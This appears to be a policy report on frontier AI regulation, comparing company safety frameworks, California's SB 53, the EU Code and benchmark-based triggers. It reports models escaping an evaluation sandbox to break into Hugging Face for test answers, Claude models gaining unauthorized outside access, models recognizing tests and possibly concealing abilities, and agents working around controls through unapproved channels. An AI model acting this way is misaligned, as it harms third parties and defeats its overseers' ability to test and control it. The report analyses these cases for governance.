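The framework clearly had some effect, because OpenAI delayed a valuable product. But the pause was short, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. According to Constantin, it announced a rewrite only on August 18, after the evidence about Astra appeared, and by then it had concluded that a framework dating mostly from 2023 no longer fitted its systems.

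### From Seoul to Brussels and Sacramento

Governments first endorsed this approach at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set its own thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable without adequate safeguards, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

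The EU adopted the structure in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code is also voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. For each systemic risk, signatories define measurable tiers based on what models can do, and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. Each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

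California went further by making a company's own framework binding. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities. These thresholds may have several tiers. If the company breaks the framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company may amend the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

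As the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others explains, the law lets companies design their own risk practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and uses disclosure to give governments evidence for later rules. AEI defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Anthropic describes the spread of frameworks as one of its policy's successes and says such voluntary standards helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but all three did come after the company frameworks and require very similar documents.

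### One framework for the company and one for the regulator

Once the law required frameworks, both companies separated their voluntary policies from their legal ones. Anthropic meets the statutory requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent in May 2026 but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, defines Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical weapons in almost the same words that the company's voluntary policy uses for High and Critical. Those definitions therefore acquired legal force in California. OpenAI's strongest promise in the voluntary policy, to halt development at Critical, did not carry over. The framework requires only that OpenAI not deploy a model while the remaining risk is above a level that OpenAI itself decides is acceptable.

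The legal document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. The Framework concerns harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document follows SB 53 and starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet the legal document's threshold but not the Framework's.

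A company that keeps a voluntary safety document separate from the legal framework SB 53 requires can rewrite the voluntary document without changing its legal obligations. SB 53 gave legal force only to the promises that each company chose to put in its legal framework, which weakens the claim that it turned the companies' safety promises into law.

Wording matters much more once a framework is binding, and the cybersecurity tier of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a dispute could arise. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend, before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber ability internally on a large scale. By itself, this requirement covers every such model. But the framework's accompanying explanation describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out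 a long series of actions without human direction. On this narrower reading, a model with High cyber ability but no such autonomy would not need the safeguards. OpenAI set no threshold for long-range autonomy, so under this reading the company would also decide when the requirement began to apply.

OpenAI can settle the question itself in a voluntary policy. If the same sentence appeared in a framework under SB 53, a court might have to choose between the two readings. This gives companies a reason to write their legal frameworks in general terms. OpenAI's legal framework describes the same cyber ability without tying it to a specific safeguard.

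### Which risk categories survived

The risk categories in SB 53 are older than the company tiers that now specify them. The executive order of October 2023 gave three examples of what made a model dangerous: helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists nearly the same dangers: expert-level help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user.

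| Risk | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Research only | No tier | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No tier | Yes | If without human oversight |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Yes | Dropped | No tier | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Part of autonomy | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
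| Automated AI research | Part of autonomy | Yes | Yes | Not separate | Not separate |

Only biological and chemical weapons are fully included in every column. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research category in 2025 because the knowledge needed to build them is classified and the materials are hard to obtain, so it could not study the risk properly outside government. Both sets of public rules still include nuclear weapons.

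OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society. Three months later, the EU Code listed harmful manipulation among its four main risks without supplying a way to measure it. OpenAI's legal document therefore has a section on manipulation, but no tiers for it. The company calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

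By contrast, neither SB 53 nor the Code has a separate category for automated AI research, although Anthropic and OpenAI both treat it as one of the most serious thresholds. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits it badly because the risk must involve a single incident, and a gradual acceleration of research is not an incident. OpenAI partly fills the gap by including self-improvement under loss of control in its legal document. California's November 2026 proposal to limit systems that design their own successors suggests that the state had also noticed the gap.

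### Fixed too early or too easy to rewrite

The law fixes the list of risks and requires companies to have a framework, but companies define the tiers and decide what happens when a model reaches one. Critics could therefore complain both that the categories became fixed before anyone understood the risks and that companies can rewrite their tiers whenever they like. These complaints seem to contradict each other, but both are partly right because they concern different parts of the system.

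The complaint about fixed categories is the weaker of the two. The main categories still apply. The Hugging Face incident was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, and both were on the list in 2023. The omission of automated research is more serious, and California would have to pass a bill to correct it. But companies can cover more risks than the law requires, and OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

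There is better evidence that tiers are too easy to rewrite. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the oversight trust. A company framework lacks most of the protection against change that Pierson saw in laws, because the people it constrains also write the amendments. The timing of the changes in October 2024 and May 2025 is consistent with companies having weakened commitments under pressure, but also with their having discovered faults in their rules only when they first applied them.

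Making the tiers harder to change would have drawbacks too. Anthropic found its original lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models, and a statute that had copied the 2023 ASL-3 list would probably now require some outdated precautions. OpenAI may soon have to revise its tiers under the EU Code. Astra's ability matches the description of Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's legal document, so OpenAI would apparently have to write a fourth to keep one tier that the model has not reached.

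A better remedy might be to change who decides whether a company has met its own standard. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) compare three ways of assigning models to tiers. Companies can do it themselves, which is fast but lacks independent checks. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carry authority but are imprecise and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body certifies each decision against published criteria. Anthropic takes a similar position in its 2026 policy, which says that outside parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

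## Can a test score serve as a trigger for safety duties?

A risk tier has no effect until somebody decides that a model has reached it, and developers usually base that decision on tests. A rule could remove that discretion by naming a test and a score, so that safeguards would apply to any model that answered, for example, 80 percent of the questions correctly. Such a trigger would measure ability more directly than training compute does, but only while the test still works and the developer accepts the result.

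### From a described danger to a safeguard

Most company policies describe dangerous abilities and compare those descriptions with test results, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains. For biological weapons, the steps run roughly as follows:

1. The developer describes a capability threshold, such as a model that significantly helps people with basic science training to make a weapon.
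2. It chooses a test related to that ability. One is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for which expert virologists wrote questions about practical laboratory work.
3. It runs the test and gets a score.
4. It compares the score with a trigger, the result it treats as evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.
5. It applies the safeguards for that tier.

Comparing a score with a threshold is simple arithmetic, but people have to decide which test stands in for the danger, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and what score should trigger concern. In February 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft policy that left the score undecided. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) listed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with a threshold of "X%" and offered 15 percent as an example, beside an average of 22.1 percent for expert virologists. According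 to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the earlier Grok 4 scored 60 percent on the text questions. The test alone can't show whether Grok 4 was far more dangerous than the draft's example allowed for or 15 percent was much too low a threshold.

### xAI's fixed scores

By August 2025 xAI had dropped the VCT threshold and adopted two other fixed scores. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set these conditions for releasing a model:

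- The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- It lies on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a test of honesty. MASK finds out what a model believes in a neutral setting, then gives it a reason to lie and checks whether it contradicts that belief.

Both conditions concern a model's behavior rather than its dangerous abilities, but they show how a fixed score works in practice. Six days after the framework's date, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI released the model anyway, arguing that the result was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for coding, not as a general assistant. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that the framework made no exception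 for a model's intended use.

The next models came close to the 50 percent limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, gives two results for the same model, one above the limit and one below. Later versions of the test changed what counted as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) used a modified MASK. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role.

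| Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of MASK | Under 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Original | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning on | 47% | Original | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning off | 63% | Original | No |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning on | 49% | Original | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.9% | Regraded | Yes, but xAI had dropped the limit |

The regrading is defensible, because an actor reading a villain's lines isn't lying. But a 50 percent limit is a very different standard on a test where models score 2 percent.

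The other condition was ambiguous. In November 2025, xAI reported that the filter screening users' questions missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions, and 20 percent when the tester added text designed to trick it. The model can still refuse a question that the filter misses. But if the filter were the only safeguard, Grok 4.1 would meet the 1-in-20 limit on the first figure and far exceed it on the second, and the framework does not specify which figure counts.

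xAI kept both scores in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote in December to comply with California's SB 53. That law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so from January 2026 a missed score could in principle have become a legal violation. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, contains no numerical limits and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment".

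The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded companies on evidence collected before that change. It had already concluded that nothing connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to the company's release decisions. The institute still urged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt measurable thresholds, which would at least let outsiders check a company's claims. SpaceXAI states that Grok 4.6 is below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological knowledge, but the published framework gives no figure to compare with the model's VCT score of 67.4 percent.

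### Ruling a danger out

Anthropic's policy in 2025 used tests differently. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. A test result could therefore show that a model didn't need the stricter safeguards, but Anthropic didn't have to prove that a model was dangerous before applying them.

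This rule mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed them. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below the threshold not to need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, evaluated alongside it, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

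The tests included virology questions, longer virology tasks and sessions with experts, but the most informative was probably a trial with people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

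*Claude 4*, a set of technical notes on the models, reports that the control group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, each with a margin of 13 points. The group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk. A fixed trigger at 2.8 would not have required new safeguards for Opus 4, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

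The margins of error support that caution. The improvement would be only 1.3-fold if the true averages were 38 and 50 percent, but 6.3-fold if they were 12 and 76 percent. Groups of this size can show that a model helps, but they can't reliably distinguish a 2.5-fold improvement from a 2.8-fold one.

Requiring a developer to rule a danger out also has drawbacks. Anthropic's new filters sometimes block legitimate questions and use extra computation, and the company may have imposed them on a model that didn't need them. It reserved the right to remove them if further testing cleared the model. The method also relies heavily on the developer's judgment, since nobody outside Anthropic decided what "sufficiently far" meant.

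As models improve, fewer of them pass safety tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026 also began with a danger the company couldn't rule out. Once no new model can pass, the safeguards become standard and the test no longer affects which models get them.

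### Benchmarks in the AI Act

The AI Act gives benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) a legal role but sets no passing score. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that benchmarks are one way to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities. They are also among the Annex XIII criteria that the Commission may use to designate models below the compute threshold, so a smaller model could qualify by performing as well as the leading ones.

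*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), published by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, describes a way to turn this into a threshold. It would combine many benchmarks into one score, weighted using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. The regulator would then choose a reference model, whose score would set the threshold.

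Suppose the combined score gives a weight of 0.5 to mathematics, 0.3 to coding and 0.2 to virology. A reference model that scores 70, 60 and 50 gets a combined score of 63. A new model that scores 80, 62 and 40 gets 66.6 and crosses the threshold, although it is worse at virology. The method identifies generally capable models, as the Act's definition requires, but it wouldn't show which of them could help make a pathogen.

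Hobbhahn and colleagues also recommend a group of experts to choose the benchmarks, updates every six months, and measures against companies that deliberately underperform on the tests. Their study does not represent the Commission's position. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study in the same series, proposes combining capability triggers with tests of safety. But suitable tests may not exist yet. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) argues that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks in EU law.

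California briefly considered a reference model too. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model that could be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have kept the law's coverage from shrinking as training methods improved. But the best models of the time had used at most about 5 × 10^25 operations, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that didn't exist. Legislators later replaced this alternative with the $100 million cost condition.

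### How tests wear out

A reference score can go out of date quickly. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects, and reported a best score of 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude could use tools, which probably accounts for part of the rise. Still, a trigger of 50 percent would have seemed remote when the exam appeared, and the best models passed it in less than two years.

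Saturation is the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk reached it quickly, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, with the VCT as an exception when Epoch AI wrote. xAI's April 2026 results show how unevenly this happens:

| Test | Human baseline | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
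|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, hazardous biology knowledge | 61% | 87% | 91% |
| VCT, virology troubleshooting | 22% | 55% | 54% |
| ProtocolQA, failed laboratory protocols | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| FigQA, scientific figures | 77% | 29% | 66% |
| CloningScenarios, genetic cloning | 60% | 45% | 67% |

A trigger set at the human baseline on WMDP would catch nearly every model. Even Grok Code Fast 1, which was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous ability xAI measured, scored 72 percent. A baseline trigger on FigQA would catch neither model in the table. The text of a model card can also be out of date. xAI describes Grok 4.20 as below the human baseline on CloningScenarios, which was true of Grok 4.1, but the card's own figures for Grok 4.20 contradict this.

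A test can also fail before models master it. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems during training (contamination) and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and this kind of faulty grading lowers them, so a trigger based on the test could have imposed duties on a model that had memorized the answers and missed one that had solved the problems properly.

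### Tester effort and models that recognize tests

Scores also depend on elicitation, which is how hard a tester tries to draw out what a model can do. A tester may give the model tools, let it reason for longer, or remove the training that makes it refuse. xAI gave Grok Code Fast 1 tools when testing it for dangerous abilities, because it expected the model to do better with them, but ran MASK without tools. Neither choice is unreasonable, but both affect the scores.

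If a high score brings new duties, a developer has a reason to put less effort into testing. Even an honest developer might stop once the result looks safe. Outsiders may discover months later that better instructions or tools would have raised the model's score above the trigger.

A model may behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In xAI's April 2026 safety audits, Grok 4.20 had a 9 percent rate of voicing awareness that it was being tested, down from 10 percent for Grok 4. xAI acknowledges that these figures don't rule out awareness that a model doesn't express.

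A model might recognize a test and still do its best, so recognition alone doesn't prove that it is hiding anything. Concealment is the biggest problem where a low score clears a model, because a tester who sees only the score can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

### How chance affects a trigger

Even a perfect test gives different results depending on which questions it happens to contain. Suppose a model would answer 78 percent of all possible questions correctly, and a rule applies at 80 percent. The typical error in its measured score is:

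standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the true success rate and *n* is the number of questions. For a model with a true rate of 78 percent, the standard error on 100 questions is √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100), or about 4.1 percentage points. That is about twice the gap between the model's true rate and the trigger of 80 percent. The model has a 36.6 percent chance of scoring 80 or more on a single run. A more capable model, with a true rate of 82 percent, has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 80.

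If the rule applies as soon as any run reaches 80 percent, testing the 78 percent model three times with fresh questions raises its chance of triggering the rule to about 75 percent. If the developer can instead pick the lowest of the three results, the chance falls to about 5 percent. So the rule has to specify how many runs count and how to combine their scores.

Longer tests reduce this error, but slowly. With 1,000 questions, the 78 percent model reaches the trigger about 7 percent of the time, and getting that below 1 percent would take more than 2,000 questions. These figures assume that questions are independent. If ten of them concern the same experiment, a model that misunderstands it may fail all ten, and the real error will be larger.

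This matters in practice. Grok 4.1 scored 49 percent on MASK's 1,000 questions, and a model whose true dishonesty rate was exactly 50 percent, too high to meet xAI's condition, would score 49 percent or lower about 27 percent of the time.

A regulator can allow for chance by clearing only models that score well below the trigger. On the 100-question test, it might require a score under 72 percent, about two standard errors below 80. A model with a true rate of 80 percent would then be cleared only about 2 percent of the time. This rule would also produce more false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 70 percent would not be cleared nearly four times in ten. Anthropic used similar reasoning in its decision on Opus 4, but without the formula.

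### What would make a trigger reliable

Despite these faults, benchmarks can detect differences that compute doesn't reflect, such as the 29-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 on difficult science questions. A virology test could also identify a small specialized model of the kind Governor Newsom thought SB 1047 would not cover. And a trigger based on ability doesn't become too high when developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute.

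Regulators would still need compute, however, for duties that apply before there is a model to test.

The most valuable evidence for a trigger would show that scores predict harm. Without it, the choice of score is mostly guesswork. Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous abilities, argues that quizzes are not enough, so the company runs trials comparing people using Claude with people using only the internet. If several such trials found that novices' success rose sharply once a model passed 60 percent on the VCT, there would be a reason to set the trigger at 60 percent.

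Even in trials with people, regulators have to choose what to count. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a later virology trial. Average scores ranged from 27 percent for the control group to 68 percent for Mythos Preview working as an agent. But participants who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier Claude model. A regulator might judge the model dangerous based on the scores, or conclude from the failures that the participants' plans still wouldn't work.

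A regulator would also want an independent tester to keep the questions secret and reproduce the developer's result with at least as much effort. Similar scores on disguised and obvious versions of a test would give some assurance that the model was not deliberately underperforming. These checks don't help if the developer can ignore the result. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though it exceeded the company's limit by almost 22 points, far more than chance could explain on a test of that length.

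## Which developers and incidents do the early definitions miss?

A company can exceed every threshold in a law and still have no duty to report a serious accident, because its duties also depend on how the law defines an incident, a developer and the release of a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems while being tested internally. OpenAI was already subject to California's SB 53, but the law did not require it to report the break-in to the state.

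### The Hugging Face incident

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with almost no connection to the internet. Without being told to, they escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test, which they had inferred might be stored there.

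The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, dates the hacking to July 9–13 and cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

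Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations, after a faulty setup left a test environment connected to the internet. When KQED reported this, no other leading developer had disclosed such a failure, and nobody in government could tell whether the others had no such failures or had not disclosed them.

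### Why SB 53 did not require a report

State officials concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

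| Event | Further conditions | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Linked to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on this scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injury |
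| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior | Open to argument |

KQED gives two reasons why OpenAI had no duty to report. The first is that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. That is true of every category of incident except deception, which requires no actual harm. The Assembly's background paper also omits the deception category.

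KQED's other reason is that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not to find out whether the models would defeat OpenAI's own controls. The exclusion better fits an April test that KQED also describes, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. Even in that test, the model went beyond the challenge and reached the wider internet.

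So the deception category is the one that might have required a report. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing in August that AI agents could now work around technical controls and cooperate through unapproved channels. That sounds like subverting controls, but the statute also requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception. It may be more like picking a lock than showing a guard a forged pass. Lawyers could also disagree about whether stealing test answers demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, though the statute's text did not compel it.

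The definition of deployment leaves a second gap. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party for use. The unreleased model in the July test therefore needed no report. The law does require a large developer's safety framework to cover the risk that models used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. But these summaries depend on the company's own judgment. OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped, so its assessment would probably have understated the risk as well.

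Other laws may still apply. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. But the state can sue only over incidents it knows about, and it knew about this one because Hugging Face and OpenAI had publicly disclosed it.

### Was the compute threshold to blame?

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave a different explanation in December. He said that California's review of its AI laws, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, had blamed the laws' reliance on the threshold of 10^26 operations. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the review with four outside experts and released it in November.

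The statute gives this explanation some support. It requires developers to report only incidents that involve models above the compute threshold, and encourages but doesn't require reports about other general-purpose models. The exclusion of models below the threshold was one of the late changes that narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of September 2025. If all the models in the July test had been trained with less than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had no duty to report, however much harm they did. OpenAI hasn't published the models' training compute. On a literal reading, a model in the middle of a huge training run isn't a frontier model until its total passes 10^26 operations.

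A developer therefore must report an event only if the model exceeds the threshold and the event fits one of the four categories. KQED's explanation concerns the event and McCandlish's concerns the model, so both can be right about the law. For this incident, the definition of the event mattered more, because lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have changed the state's conclusion. Adding loss of control without injury to the categories would have made the incident reportable if at least one of the models exceeded 10^26.

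Governor Newsom's instructions for the review also focused on which events count. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, asked for a definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those recently reported, but it did not ask for a change to the compute threshold. The recommendations Newsom announced in November do not include a new compute figure either. McCandlish's account fits the review's proposals on scope better, because they would make the 10^26 threshold much less important.

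### What the November review recommends

The review proposes that the state set baseline safety standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would include a five-person startup that has never trained a large model. The September order had asked about the narrower step of placing independent auditors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers. Some of the review's other proposals are also narrower. Only developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), which reprints a CalMatters story. Legislators will therefore have to decide separately for each duty which companies it covers.

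Independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment, so it would cover unreleased models like the one in the July test. The state would license the testers and could revoke their licenses. It would also consider assigning testers to companies, which now choose their own. At a state Senate hearing in October, a METR staff member said auditors felt "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

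Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most safety incidents, and 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. The shorter deadline would help less than it seems if it still ran from discovery, as the SB 53 deadline does. OpenAI learned of its models' part in the attack only after Hugging Face had stopped it. A developer that monitors its models poorly would discover incidents later and so report them later.

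The review would let the state limit AI that designs its own successors, and would also make developers disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their research. This is a new use for compute in regulation, because the figure would cover what a company does with its models after training them, which training compute leaves out. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could run thousands of research experiments without adding anything to its training total.

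The proposals have political support. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January, and that a revised version of the federal FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that design their own successors. The Carnegie Endowment's report, by Ziosi and others, likewise concluded that California needs fuller information about serious incidents and a response to automated research.

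### Who developed a modified model?

Whatever standards the state adopts, it will have to decide who is responsible when one company alters another's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it as an open model, whose weights anyone can copy. A bank with $20 billion in annual revenue downloads it and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further, on 20 billion tokens of customer correspondence. If the model has 100 billion parameters, fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10^11 operations per token, or 1.2 × 10^22 in total, which is 0.006 percent of the original run.

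SB 53 doesn't make clear whether the bank is now a frontier developer. The law's definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in the original training run together with any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the bank's version is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the bank itself used almost none. That phrase suggests that only a company's own computation counts, but the same sentence refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run.

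If all the earlier compute counts, the bank is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk because it had adapted a model to answer letters about overdrafts. Thousands of other large companies could be in the same position.

If only a company's own compute counts, SB 53 misses some much more serious work. An AI laboratory might spend 8 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning that makes the same open model far better at breaking into computers. The laboratory wouldn't be a frontier developer, because it has never used 10^26 operations on a model. A startup might instead add 2 × 10^25 operations to another company's model that was trained with 9 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but neither company reached it alone, so no one would be responsible for it under SB 53.

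The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have made a company responsible for its modified version of a covered model only if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible, as thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains. Under the bill, a state agency would have set the compute threshold for modifications from 2027.

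The European Union uses a proportion instead. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says that, as a rough guide, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

| Company making the change | Original compute | Added compute | SB 53, all compute counts | SB 53, only its own counts | SB 1047 | EU guideline |
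|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^22 | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible (0.006%) |
| AI laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | Responsible | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible (40%) |
| Startup | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible (22%) |

SB 1047 and the European guideline both distinguish the bank from the AI laboratory, but neither reading of SB 53 does. Neither SB 1047 nor the guideline covers the startup, but the original model already exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its first developer has duties in Europe.

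A proportional threshold exempts larger modifications as original models grow. For one of today's largest models, trained with 10^27 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^26. A company could therefore modify that model with more than three times the compute in SB 53's threshold and not become its provider under the guideline. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but will cover more modifications as computing gets cheaper. Both thresholds measure the compute used rather than how the modification changes the model. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little compute, so the company that removes the safeguards might be responsible under neither rule.

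### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies based on the characteristics of the company rather than the properties of any one model. For example, duties might begin when a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. American law already treats banks and insurers similarly, partly because their risky products change quickly. The proposal would still allow some model-specific duties within wider rules on how a developer behaves.

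They argue that counting training compute will become steadily harder, because any rule that relies on it has to answer questions like these:

- If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a developer tries a new training method and the model doesn't improve, does that compute count?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does running it become training?
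- If a covered model invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, should the law cover the new model too?

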